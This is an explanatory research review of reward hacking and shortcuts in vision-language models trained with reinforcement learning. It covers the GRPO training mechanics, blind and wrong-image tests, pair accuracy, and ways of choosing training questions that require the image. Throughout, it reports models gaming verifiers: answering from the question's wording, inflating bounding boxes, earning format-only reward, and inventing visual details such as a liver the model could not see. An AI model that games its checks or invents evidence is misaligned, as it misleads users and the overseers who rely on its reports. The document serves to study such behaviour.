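# Reward hacking and shortcuts in visual reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

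## How visual reasoning models are trained by reward, and what counts as an exploit

A vision-language model is a language model that also receives images or video frames. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many such models to reason about what an image shows. The model answers questions about pictures, a program scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score usually depends only on the final answer and its format. This allows reward hacking, in which the score rises but the ability it was meant to measure does not improve. For example, a model may answer from the wording of the question without using the image, output many boxes to raise an object-detection score, or call a zoom tool and ignore the crop it returns.

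Reward hacking is common outside vision too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests AI agents on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In its November 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Two months earlier, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concluded that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, that the evidence on whether they hack more often is mixed, and that nobody has a fix that holds up as capabilities grow. Most of that evidence comes from coding and other agent work. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a difficulty specific to images. A text-based reward that takes little compute can hardly check a claim about a picture, so a model can gain reward while its visual reasoning gets worse.

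### From pixels to tokens

Many experiments in this field start from Qwen2.5-VL or Qwen3-VL, two model families that the Chinese company Alibaba releases for anyone to download. Both have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the picture into small squares and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A projector, which Alibaba calls a "merger", converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for text. The language model then writes the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

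In Qwen2.5-VL the squares are 14 pixels on a side, and the projector is a small two-layer network that takes in neighbouring vectors as a group, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). The groups are two by two in both the Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL families, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Each visual token in Qwen2.5-VL therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels, and a picture 840 pixels wide and 560 high takes up 600 places in the model's input.

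*A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the image vectors then enter the language model's context like those of any other token, and the model attends to image and text together as it writes. This design does not force the model to use the visual tokens. The language model in Qwen2.5-VL began as a text-only system, and it can often produce a fluent and even correct answer from the question alone. Qwen2.5-VL's developers first trained the encoder with an objective modelled on CLIP, a method that matches pictures to captions. They then trained all three parts together on questions about images, and finally adapted the full model to long videos. By the time reinforcement learning starts, the model already has ways of answering visual questions, and the reward mostly changes which of them dominate.

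### One training step

Supervised fine-tuning, the older way to teach a model to reason, trains it to reproduce example responses token by token. Reinforcement learning needs no example to copy. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (Sarch, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which each training item consists of an image, a question and a correct answer that a program can check. The policy, which is the model in training, writes a reasoning trace followed by an answer. When an automatic check supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program or model that does the checking is the verifier, and each complete sampled response is a rollout.

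Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a typical recipe in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. They sample five responses per question. Each response earns half a point for a correct answer (the answer reward) and half a point for placing exactly one non-empty answer between the required tags (the format reward). In their main runs, they freeze the encoder and projector and train only the language model. The visual tokens therefore stay the same, and training can improve only how the language model uses them. Other recipes also update the encoder.

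Suppose the image is a bar chart, the question asks which year from 2015 to 2019 had the highest sales, and the stored answer is 2019. Two of the five rollouts answer 2019, three give another year, and all five use the tags properly. The two correct rollouts each get a reward of 1, and the other three each get 0.5.

The common algorithm for turning such rewards into a weight update is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier methods trained a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with the others in its group. For a group of G responses, the advantage of response i is

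Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Here the mean is 0.7. The deviations are 0.3, 0.3, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. Their squares average 0.06, so the standard deviation is about 0.245. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.3 / 0.245, or about +1.22, and each wrong one gets about −0.82. These figures use the population standard deviation. Software that divides by G − 1 instead would give about +1.10 and −0.73. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice of divisor among the things that affect the estimate.

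The half point for format doesn't change the advantages in this group, because all five responses earned it. It matters when formatting varies. If all five answers were wrong and only one had correctly formatted tags, that wrong answer would get an advantage of +2.0.

One of the two correct responses may have compared the heights of the bars, while the other may have picked the last year the question mentions, assuming that sales grow. Both get an advantage of +1.22. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a response, so if the second response includes a sentence about a tall blue bar that is not in the chart, training makes that sentence more likely too.

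Training reinforces any habit that beats the policy's current average on a question. Suppose 40% of responses to a question are usually correct, so that a correct response gets +1.22 and a wrong one gets −0.82. A habit that gives the right answer 60% of the time then averages 0.6 × 1.22 − 0.4 × 0.82, or about +0.41, and grows stronger. Random choice among four options is right only 25% of the time, so the penalties for wrong guesses outweigh the rewards for lucky ones. It averages about −0.31 and becomes less common. If the training charts mostly show growth, training will reinforce "name the last year" just as it reinforces reading the bars.

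A correct response gets a larger advantage when correct responses are rare. If only one of five well-formatted responses is correct, its advantage is +2.0, even if the model guessed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a known bias of dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions where nearly all responses earn the same reward. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, but this puts less weight on hard questions with a few correct responses, from which the model may learn the most. When all five responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

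Two mechanisms limit how far training moves the policy. The first is clipping. The algorithm divides each token's probability under the new weights by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout, and clipping limits the effect of this ratio when it strays too far from 1. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the standard form. The second is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before training. The divergence is zero when the two agree. If the reference gave "yes" and "no" equal odds and the policy now gives "yes" a 90% probability, the divergence is about 0.37. *DeepSeekMath* adds the term β(π_ref/π_θ − 1) to each token's advantage, where π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to the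 token, and β sets the penalty's strength. For a token that has become twice as likely as in the reference, the term is −0.5β, which pushes its probability slightly back down.

RLOO and DAPO also come up often. RLOO compares each response with the average of the *other* responses in its group and, in its basic form, does not divide by the standard deviation. The correct answers above would therefore get +0.375 and the wrong ones −0.25. DAPO keeps GRPO's group comparison but sets separate limits on how far an update may raise or lower a token's probability.

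People who train these models also watch the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, because high entropy produces varied rollouts. When entropy falls close to zero, the five rollouts come out nearly identical, so their rewards match and learning stops.

### Reward hacking and shortcuts

Yao and colleagues distinguish two measures of a response y to an image and question x. The verifier computes the training reward r(x, y), while what they call oracle correctness, o(x, y), records whether the response does what the task asks. Reward hacking raises r while o stays the same or falls. For example, when they trained a small model on chart questions and rewarded only the format, reward rose 4.7-fold and accuracy 1.1-fold.

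Nobody can compute o for every response during training. If they could, they would use it as the reward. In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues estimate o afterwards, using a much larger vision-language model as the judge, and they acknowledge that the judge's biases may affect their hacking rates. Published hacking rates of this kind therefore compare the proxy used in training with a better proxy, rather than with o itself.

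Definitions also differ in whether true performance must fall. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) counts a model as reward hacking if it exploits flaws in the verification to earn more reward without getting better at the intended task. Skalse and colleagues proposed a stricter definition for reinforcement learning in general, which requires true performance to fall. A run in which reward doubles and real accuracy stays flat is a hack only under the looser definition. The looser definition suits visual reasoning better, because a model's reward may rise even if it has learned nothing about seeing.

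A shortcut, by contrast, is a way to reach a rewarded answer while skipping the visual or reasoning step the task was meant to require. Its answers may be correct on the training questions. Rogero recounts a well-known medical case in which models that Zech and colleagues had trained to find pneumonia in chest scans picked out scans from hospitals with more pneumonia patients. This works on scans from the same hospitals, but the models did much worse on scans from unfamiliar ones. In the bar-chart example, "name the last year" is also a shortcut, because r and o agree while the charts show growth but differ on the first chart that shows a decline.

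Authors disagree about whether a correct answer reached by a shortcut counts as reward hacking. Yao and colleagues say it does, at least when the response invents its evidence. Their leading example is a chart question that the model answers correctly while citing visual details that are not in the chart. Rogero classes the pneumonia models as reward hacking, although they were not trained by reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues focus on the task instead. They call a question "shortcut-accessible" if a model can answer it correctly without visual evidence, and they argue that a policy that does so has not failed to look at the image, because nothing required it to.

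The disagreement is about whether o includes reading the chart or only giving the right answer. If only the answer matters, the guesser in the bar-chart example has done the task and the question is at fault, but if the task is to read the chart, the guesser has failed and the verifier has missed it. A user who reads an invented description of a chart has been misled even if the year is right, which favours the wider definition. But calling every shortcut a hack suggests that the verifier needs repair, when often no verifier could help and someone has to replace the question. A hacking rate that counts correct answers with false evidence is not comparable with one that counts only wrong answers, so readers need to check which of the two a paper reports.

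### Why exploits arise, and where they enter

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a group at Fudan University, gives the broadest account of causes and traces reward hacking to three forces. The first is compression. What people want from a response has many dimensions, but the reward is a single number, so very different responses can get the same score. In the recipe above, a reasoning trace of several hundred words is reduced to two yes-or-no checks. The second is amplification. Training optimizes strongly for reward and, among responses that score alike, increasingly favors those that are easiest to produce. The third is co-adaptation, in which the policy and its evaluator adjust to each other over repeated rounds until they share the same blind spots.

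The first two factors provide most of the explanation for visual RLVR, since a program that compares an answer string with "2019" does not adapt. Co-adaptation becomes a concern when the verifier is itself a model, especially if developers retrain it alongside the policy. The survey presents this account as a hypothesis, and it is better at sorting known cases than at predicting new ones. For instance, Yao and colleagues found that adding a check on visual evidence made hacking more frequent when the check used simple keyword matching, whereas the hypothesis might suggest that a reward containing more information is always safer.

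Compression explains why a shortcut can score as well as careful looking, but not why a model would take the shortcut. One reason may be that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the policy already produces occasionally, and Sarch and colleagues argue that existing vision-language models rely heavily on abstract verbal reasoning. They counted visual behaviours in the written reasoning of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a set of spatial problems. The model referred to 1.44 image regions per problem on average, made 0.14 visual checks, and never backtracked. After ordinary GRPO with answer and format rewards, it referred to slightly more regions (1.8), but it no longer set any visual subgoals and still never backtracked. The counts describe what the model writes, which may not match what it computes internally. Still, they are consistent with the arithmetic above, since training cannot reward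 a careful inspection that no rollout contains. The KL penalty helps little, because it holds the policy close to a reference model with the same bias toward verbal reasoning.

The survey finds three patterns of reward hacking in vision-language models: guessing from language, reasoning chains with spurious steps, and gaming of particular metrics. For someone who trains such a model, it is more useful to sort exploits by the part of the training set-up through which they enter:

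- The question lets one in when its wording, its answer options or general knowledge are enough to find the stored answer.
- The answer score does so when the scoring rule gives credit for something other than a good answer, as when a model inflates a bounding box to cover the whole image and the rule counts a hit.
- The reasoning trace is open to exploits because the answer reward ignores it, so it can contain invented visual evidence or argue for a different conclusion from the one the model finally gives.
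- A tool call can earn a bonus for the call alone, whatever the returned crop shows and whether or not the answer depends on it.
- A term that developers add to the training objective to make the policy rely on the image is one more measured quantity, and a policy may be able to raise it by changing its output when the image changes, without reading either image correctly.

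## Testing whether answers depend on the image

A model that reads a bar chart can get the same score as one that always names the last year in the question. Researchers tell the two apart by changing what the model sees and checking how its answers change. The simplest test is to remove the image, while the most informative one requires a second training run.

### Removing the image

A blind test evaluates a trained model without its images. The tester can delete the visual tokens or replace each image with a gray, black or white canvas. If accuracy barely falls, the model could have produced most of its correct answers without the images.

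Removing the image can produce different behavior from replacing it with a gray canvas. Ye and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B sometimes refuses to answer when it is given no image, but never when it is given a gray canvas. When the question asks for a coordinate on a plot and the canvas is empty, the model answers 0 every time, in the required format. The smaller 3B model also gives a fixed coordinate, which happened to be correct for 2.5% to 8% of the questions.

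In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL39K, a large collection of visual reasoning questions, and tested it on six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. The policy they trained with DAPO averaged 55.8% with images and 56.3% from text alone. They concluded that training had produced a "blind reasoner" and called this reward hacking.

That comparison uses the weaker of their two 7B runs:

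| 7B policy | Real images | Blank images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
| DAPO | 55.8% | 55.4% | 56.3% |

At 3B, DAPO had beaten GRPO by 54.7% to 51.9%. Its 7B run therefore gained only about one point from a model more than twice the size, which suggests that something went wrong in training. The half-point advantage for text alone is also an average of rises on three benchmarks and falls on the other three. The better GRPO policy lost 3.7 points without images. (The paper prints its text-only score on the MathVista benchmark as 34.1%, but the stated drop and the average both imply 62.0%.)

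Still, the GRPO policy kept 94% of its accuracy without seeing the images. One reason is that the text of many questions already contains what the model needs. In a geometry example from Gao and colleagues, the text says that two lines are parallel, gives two angles as 35° and 40°, and asks for a third. The figure adds only the arrangement. Another question asks which statement about making ammonia is false, which a student could answer from a chemistry textbook. A policy that had learned to use images carefully would also score well on such questions without them, so high blind accuracy here reflects the benchmark.

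Other examples are more suspicious. On the angle question, the DAPO policy worked out 75° from the text and then chose the correct option, 105°. On a bar-chart question whose text contains no sales figures, it listed six figures without seeing the chart, and all six match those it gave when it could see the chart. Guessing is very unlikely to produce that match. The model may have memorized the question, or the error may have been introduced later, when Gao and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to shorten the printed reasoning.

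Their blind scores on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, are also hard to reconcile with other results. Both policies scored about 34% from text alone, while Ye and colleagues' trained models scored only 9% to 13% without images. Gao and colleagues' untrained 7B model scored 8.0%, even though they only masked random patches of each picture. Differences in prompts and scoring, or overlap between training and test questions, might explain part of the gap. The GRPO run is good evidence that many benchmark questions need no image, but the exact share is uncertain until the gap is explained.

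A blind test is also limited because it shows only what a model can do without the image, which may differ from what it does with the image. A model that can solve a problem from its text alone may still use the image when it is provided.

### Correcting for guessing

Some blind answers are correct by luck, especially on multiple-choice questions. Dividing the blind score by the score with images counts these lucky answers as if they were evidence of a shortcut. Ye and colleagues subtract the chance level from both scores first:

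retention = (blind − chance) / (with image − chance)

Chance accuracy is the average of 1/k for multiple-choice questions, where k is the number of options, and zero for free-form questions. A retention of 1 means the model does as well without the image as with it, and 0 means it does no better than guessing when the image is removed.

They applied this to the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on BLINK, a benchmark of perception tasks, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematics problems with diagrams:

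| Benchmark | With image | Blind | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.377 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse, multiple choice | 0.465 | 0.394 | 0.260 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The raw ratios suggest that images matter about equally little on both. But on BLINK, the model was only 0.493 − 0.377 = 0.116 above chance with the image and 0.409 − 0.377 = 0.032 above it without. It lost almost three quarters of its real advantage over guessing. On MathVerse the margins were 0.205 and 0.134, so it kept about two thirds. (The retention column uses unrounded scores, so it differs slightly from what these margins give.)

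The correction depends on choosing the right chance level. HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and false descriptions, uses yes-or-no questions. The same HallusionBench scores give a retention of 0.79 if chance is set to zero and −0.26 if it is set to one half. The formula also assumes a guesser picks each option equally often. If "yes" is correct 60% of the time, a model can score above chance by always answering "yes".

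Small denominators also make retention unreliable. On the multiple-choice questions in a sample of ViRL39K, InternVL3-9B scored 29.4% with images, when chance was 26.8%. Its retention was −2.4, with a 95% interval from −18 to 6.5, which is too wide to be useful. Free-form questions avoid this problem. On the free-form questions in the same sample, InternVL3-9B kept 48% of its accuracy without images and Google's Gemma-3 kept 73%. Gao and colleagues trained on ViRL39K, so their policies could probably earn a good deal of reward from text alone.

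### Showing the wrong image

Another test shows the model a picture from a different question. This keeps the input realistic, and it also reveals whether individual answers change. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used both gray canvases and wrong images to test three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on medical questions. The first had no medical training. The second had reinforcement learning on text-only medical questions, and the third on questions with images from a dataset called PMC-VQA. They drew 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. These are the results on VQA-RAD, a benchmark of radiology scans:

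| Model | Real image | Gray canvas | Wrong image | Share of accuracy kept with gray canvas | Answers that changed with wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 54% | 44% | 45% | 81% | 43% |
| Text-only training | 63% | 51% | 49% | 81% | 42% |
| Image-text training | 63% | 44% | 46% | 70% | 29% |

The text-trained model and the model without medical training both retained 81% of their accuracy. Zafar and colleagues treat this figure as proof that the text-trained model exploits shortcuts in the text, but it is no evidence that training made the problem worse. They also did not correct for guessing, although some of the questions, such as "Is the liver normal?", can be answered yes or no. If guessing scored 40%, corrected retention would be 29% for the model without medical training, 48% for the text-trained one and 17% for the image-trained one. Each benchmark has 100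 questions, so each accuracy is uncertain by almost 10 percentage points either way.

They concluded from the last column that the image-trained model mostly ignores images, since 71% of its answers stayed the same. But its accuracy fell by 17 points with the wrong images, so at least 17 of the 29 answers that changed went from right to wrong. The model without medical training changed 43 answers and lost only 9 points. On this benchmark, image-text training seems to have made the model change its answers less often but benefit more from the correct image.

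PMC-VQA gives much better evidence of shortcuts. Image-text training raised accuracy on it from 50% to 57% with real images and from 29% to 48% with gray canvases, so most of what the model learned about these questions works without the image.

Zafar and colleagues also measured how often models describe visual evidence that makes no difference to the answer. They flagged a response as making a visual claim if it used words like "visible" or "irregular" to add something that was not in the question. They called the claim ungrounded if the model gave the same answer with the wrong image. Ungrounded claims appeared in 38% of all responses from the model without medical training, 40% after text-only training and 43% after image-text training. On VQA-RAD the rates were 41%, 40% and 48%. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a summary by the same researchers, describes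 the 38–43% as a share of visual claims, but the ungrounded share among responses that make a visual claim is higher, at 53% to 61%.

In one case, the text-trained model was asked whether the liver was normal, but was shown a chest X-ray instead of the abdominal CT scan. It noted that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, then described a liver of normal size and shape, which it had clearly invented. The overall rates are less clear, because the measure counts an unchanged answer as ungrounded even when both livers are normal and the model read both scans correctly.

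### One question, two images with different answers

Testers can remove this ambiguity by choosing the second image so that the correct answer must change. Suppose two bar charts come with the same question, which year had the highest sales. The answer is 2019 for the first chart and 2016 for the second. A model that always names the last year gets one of the two right, for an ordinary accuracy of 50%. Pair accuracy gives credit only if both answers are right:

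PairAcc = (1/N) Σⱼ C(j, a) × C(j, b)

Here N is the number of pairs, and C is 1 if the model answers that member of pair j correctly and 0 otherwise. The two members of a pair differ only in the image, so a policy that ignores the image effectively receives the same input twice. If it always picks its most likely next token, it gives the same answer both times. No answer is correct for both images, so at least one C in every pair is 0, which makes every product 0 and pair accuracy zero.

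The proof fails if the model samples its answers at random. A blind policy that answers 2019 with probability p and 2016 otherwise gets both charts right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. Pair accuracy is also stricter than ordinary accuracy. A model that reads each chart correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, has a pair accuracy of 64%.

Ye and colleagues built 600 pairs of coordinate plots on which a model must give the position of a named point. Without training on them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 76.8% of the pairs, InternVL3-9B 68.1%, Qwen2.5-VL-3B 45.5% and Gemma-3 33.3%. All four scored zero without images, even Gemma-3, which kept 73% of its accuracy on ordinary free-form questions when it could not see the images. Because the plots are computer-generated, success on them is weak evidence that a model can read photographs or medical scans.

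A related test moves information from the text into the image while keeping the answer the same. *SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 physics problems in four versions. The first puts everything in text. The second moves the structure of the system, such as the layout of a circuit, into a diagram, and the third also moves the labels and quantities. The fourth presents the entire problem as an image, with the text in handwriting. Across 15 models, average accuracy fell from 49.2% on the first version to 46.1%, 38.7% and 35.8% on the next three. The largest drop came with the third version, where the models had to read quantities from the diagram and match them to the right objects. A group of 100 high-school students did about equally well on all four versions, so the images were readable.

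This test helps when the text describes the figure, as it often does in Gao and colleagues' benchmarks. If a model does well only when the facts are in the text, its score on the original question overstates its ability to read diagrams. The model may still be using the diagrams but misreading them.

### Training without images

Because all of these tests examine a finished model, they can show that its answers depend on images but not that it learned anything from the images in training. A model may have been able to read diagrams before reinforcement learning began, and training may have improved only its algebra. Blind training checks for this by repeating the training run without images and then evaluating the resulting model with real ones.

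Ye and colleagues did this on Geometry3K. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO for 100 steps on 1,288 questions and tested it on 601 others. They rewarded correct answers, kept the vision encoder frozen, and used three random seeds per condition. The conditions differed only in what came with each training question: the real image, a caption that a model had written without knowing the question, a gray canvas, or nothing.

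Before training, the model scored 0.175 with real test images, 0.090 with gray canvases and 0.068 with no image. The table shows the gains over those scores:

| Trained with | Gain with real test images | Share of the real-image gain | Gain with gray test canvases | Gain with no test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | +0.238 | 1 | +0.019 | +0.036 |
| Captions | +0.171 | 0.72 | +0.024 | +0.037 |
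| No images | +0.137 | 0.57 | +0.015 | +0.044 |
| Gray canvases | +0.125 | 0.52 | +0.014 | +0.032 |

More than half of the improvement appeared even though the model never saw a diagram in training. The share was larger at 7B, where training with real images raised the number of correct answers by 149 and training with gray canvases raised it by 116, for a recovery share of 116/149, or 0.78. The 7B comparison has only one run per condition, and the share's 95% interval is 0.64 to 0.92.

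The last two columns show that no 3B condition gained more than 0.05 when the test images were removed. So the blind-trained model needs diagrams at test time to show its improvement, even though it was trained without them. A blind test alone would have shown only that the trained model depends heavily on images, and a reader might have wrongly concluded that training had improved its visual perception.

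Two other groups found similar gains. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, also trained Qwen2.5-VL on Geometry3K, using blank images, random images from other questions, or questions with the text removed. All three kinds of training improved accuracy on normal test questions. The 3B model had its highest average over several benchmarks after ordinary training, but the 7B model had its highest after training with random images. Xiang and colleagues masked every image in a set of physics training problems, and training still improved accuracy on problems with intact images.

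Training without images takes as much compute as the original run, and the difference between the two runs doesn't measure visual learning alone. A policy without images gives fewer correct answers, so fewer of its groups contain both right and wrong responses for GRPO to compare. Real images may help partly by providing more useful rewards, which can strengthen any kind of reasoning.

### Are blind gains reward hacking?

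Gao and colleagues describe high blind scores as reward hacking, because the policy earns its reward from patterns in language. Xiang and colleagues give a similar explanation for the gains from blind training. Further controls, such as deleting text from the training questions and varying the share of masked images, led them to conclude that the gains probably come from leftover language, problem templates and statistical regularities in the dataset.

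Zhang and colleagues interpret the same kind of result more favorably. In their view, a model without a diagram has to invent one. If it then reasons correctly and happens to reach the stored answer, the reward strengthens the correct reasoning along with the invented details. At test time, the model can apply the better reasoning to a real diagram.

The Geometry3K results mostly support this second view. If training without images had taught the model to guess answers from the wording, its accuracy should have risen almost as much without test images as with them. It rose by 0.137 with real test images and by only 0.044 without, so better guessing from text could explain perhaps a third of the gain. The model might also have learned which answers are plausible in geometry, which could help it choose an answer when it can read a diagram only partially.

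Pair accuracy supports the same conclusion. On 300 pairs of plots where the target's location is marked and the model must give its value, training with real geometry images raised the 3B model's pair accuracy by 0.143, and training with gray canvases raised it by 0.138. A policy that ignores images scores zero on these pairs, so training with gray canvases must have made the model better at using images in at least this simple way.

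A model trained without real images might improve because it learns to state its answer in a form that the scoring program can read. Ye and colleagues checked this by looking only at the 497 test questions for which the program could already extract an answer from the untrained model. On those questions, training with no images raised the score by 0.107 and training with gray canvases raised it by 0.101, about half of the 0.200 gain from real images. Easier extraction therefore doesn't explain all of the improvement, but it probably explains some of it, since the other 104 questions make up 17% of the test and contributed about a third of the gain from training without real images.

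Blind training also seems to teach the model to make certain mistakes. On the harder plots, where the model must find a named point, it lowered the score slightly, by 0.028. Each of the three gray-canvas runs failed on 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and 39 of these pairs were the same in all three runs. The runs also nearly always gave the same wrong answers. The most common mistake was answering 1 when the correct coordinate was −1. Lengths and angles in geometry problems are rarely negative, so the model may have learned to give positive answers more often. Runs with real images made many of the same mistakes, which suggests that they come from the training questions and answers rather than the missing images.

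The medical results support the hacking view most clearly. On PMC-VQA, accuracy rose by 19 points with gray canvases but by only 7 with real images. If training had mainly improved skills that the model applies to images, accuracy should have risen more with real images.

*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) introduces a benchmark that separates perception from reasoning. It finds that reinforcement learning mainly improves perception, and that gains in reasoning largely follow from better perception. This is compatible with blind gains, because the finding doesn't establish what caused perception to improve. Ye and colleagues' marked plots show that a seemingly perceptual skill can improve without training images.

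As in the bar-chart example, whether a gain counts as a shortcut depends on the task. A blind-trained model that solves more unseen geometry problems has improved at geometry, even though the training images didn't teach it to. But a model meant to read medical images has found a shortcut if it earns most of its new reward without them. Comparing the blind-trained model's gains on real and blank test images separates these cases. Similar gains on both suggest a shortcut in the questions, while a gain only on real images suggests a skill that carries over to them.

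The size of the blind gains may also depend on the model. Both Geometry3K experiments used Qwen2.5-VL, and Ye and colleagues note earlier work in which some Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. Such models might improve after almost any training on mathematics problems. But when Ye and colleagues trained the 7B model on coordinate scenes whose questions give no clue to the answer, it learned the answer format perfectly in the gray-canvas runs and gained essentially nothing in accuracy.

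## Choosing training questions that need the image

Blind training can produce real gains because many questions test algebra or general knowledge as well as perception. A developer who wants reinforcement learning to improve perception therefore needs questions that the model can't answer correctly without the image. The model should also answer them correctly some of the time but not always, so that GRPO has right and wrong responses to compare. Ye and colleagues call this combination "visual resolvability" and built a training set around it.

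### Auditing a question set

A developer can measure both properties before training. Ye and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question from the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the image and 16 without it, then scored them with the correctness check used in training. If b is the success rate with the image and q is the rate without it, the question's visual necessity is

Δq = b − q

Suppose the model correctly names the peak year in a bar chart in 12 of 16 attempts with the chart and 10 of 16 without it. The visual necessity is 0.125, and a policy that ignores the chart can still earn most of the reward. If the chart peaks in a middle year, the model might succeed in 9 of 16 attempts with the image and 1 of 16 without it, for a visual necessity of 0.5.

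The average was about 0.13 for the questions that Ye and colleagues audited from ViRL39K, the collection behind Gao and colleagues' "blind reasoner".

Sixteen responses give a noisy estimate for any single question. If the model succeeds half the time with or without the image, b will still exceed q by luck about 43% of the time, so a filter that keeps every question with a positive Δq would keep nearly half of these unsuitable questions. Requiring at least four more successes with the image lowers the share kept to about 11%. Ye and colleagues used the audit only to describe whole question sets, where such errors average out. Their experiments don't show whether filtering an ordinary set by visual necessity would improve training.

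The second property depends on how often a group of responses contains both outcomes. If each response is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a group of G responses is mixed is

P = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all the responses are correct and that all are wrong. For groups of five and p = 0.5, P is 1 − 0.031 − 0.031, or about 0.94. For p = 0.95 or p = 0.05, it is 1 − 0.774, or about 0.23, so more than three quarters of the groups carry no information about correctness.

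Some of these easy questions will pass an audit. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p = 0.95, there is a 56% chance of at least one wrong answer in 16 attempts. Questions also get easier as the model learns, so some recipes repeat the check during training. DAPO keeps only questions whose current responses include both right and wrong answers. The recipe in *Monet* (2025) uses questions whose group accuracy is above zero but below a set threshold. Both filters select only for difficulty, so a question with an irrelevant picture still passes if the model gets it right half the time.

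### A question that only the image can answer

Ye and colleagues wrote a program that draws labeled points on a coordinate plane. One scene has eight points, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. That point, K8, is at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In a second image, the program moves only K8, to (6, −1). K8 is still the lowest point, but the answer to the same question is now 6, so a model can't determine the answer from the text alone.

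Some of the other pairs change which point is lowest. Others change the picture but keep the same answer, to penalize a policy that gives a new answer whenever the picture looks different.

The same scene supports three kinds of question, which differ in how much help they give:

- In cued readout, the question names K8 and an arrow marks it, so the model only has to read the coordinate.
- In find-and-bind, the question names K8 but there is no arrow, so the model must first locate the label.
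- In discovery, the question gives only the relation "smallest y-coordinate", so the model must work out which point it refers to.

The training set for Qwen2.5-VL-7B combined discovery questions with a simpler probe that asks for the label of the lowest point. It came from 720 scene programs, each with two images and two questions, which gave 2,880 prompts. Training used the ordinary answer and format rewards. The two images in a pair went into separate response groups, with no bonus for getting both right. Before training, only 133 of 46,080 blind responses were correct, and 93% of the prompts had both a positive visual necessity and a mix of right and wrong answers.

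The training scenes had 8 or 12 points. For the main test, Ye and colleagues generated new scenes with 20 points. They had set numerical criteria for a valid test in advance, and only the 20-point scenes met them all. The 8-point scenes failed because the untrained model answered 57% of the questions correctly from a written caption alone, almost as many as the 58.5% it answered correctly from the image. With 20 points, it answered only 13% correctly from the caption.

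These are the accuracies on the 20-point scenes, with real images at test time:

| Task | Untrained | Real images, 30 steps | Real images, 100 steps | Gray canvases, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cued readout | 0.610 | 0.820 | 0.890 | 0.640 |
| Find-and-bind | 0.620 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.680 |
| Discovery | 0.425 | 0.740 | 0.875 | 0.385 |
| Naming the point | 0.825 | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.850 |

Accuracy on the discovery questions more than doubled, and the model also improved on the two cued tasks, which were not in the training set. When the test images were gray, the model trained on real images got none of the 200 discovery questions right.

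Over four seeds, training on real images raised discovery accuracy by 0.321 on average, while training on gray canvases lowered it by 0.033. This is the reverse of the Geometry3K result, but the task design nearly guarantees it. At the first step, 58% to 67% of discovery groups contained both right and wrong answers with real images, compared with 2% to 5% with gray canvases, so the model trained on gray canvases had almost nothing to learn from except the format reward.

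### Putting the answer in the text

A more informative comparison keeps the image and the reward but adds a shortcut. Ye and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, describe each training image without seeing the question, then put the description in the prompt. From these descriptions alone, the untrained 7B model could answer 58% of the discovery questions on 8-point scenes and 44.5% on 12-point scenes.

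The policy trained with captions earned about as much reward as the policy trained without them, and both reached a training accuracy between 0.97 and 0.99 by step 30. But on 20-point scenes with the image alone, its discovery accuracy rose by only 0.120, compared with 0.323 for the runs without captions. The result was similar in all three seeds. Supplying captions at test time raised its accuracy to 0.655 at most, still below the worst run without captions, so the unfamiliar format of a prompt with no caption doesn't explain the gap.

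This is the clearest evidence that a shortcut in the question can displace visual learning even when the image is present and the reward is correct. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen two equally successful runs. Many questions couldn't be answered from the captions, though, and the policy still got somewhat better at using the image.

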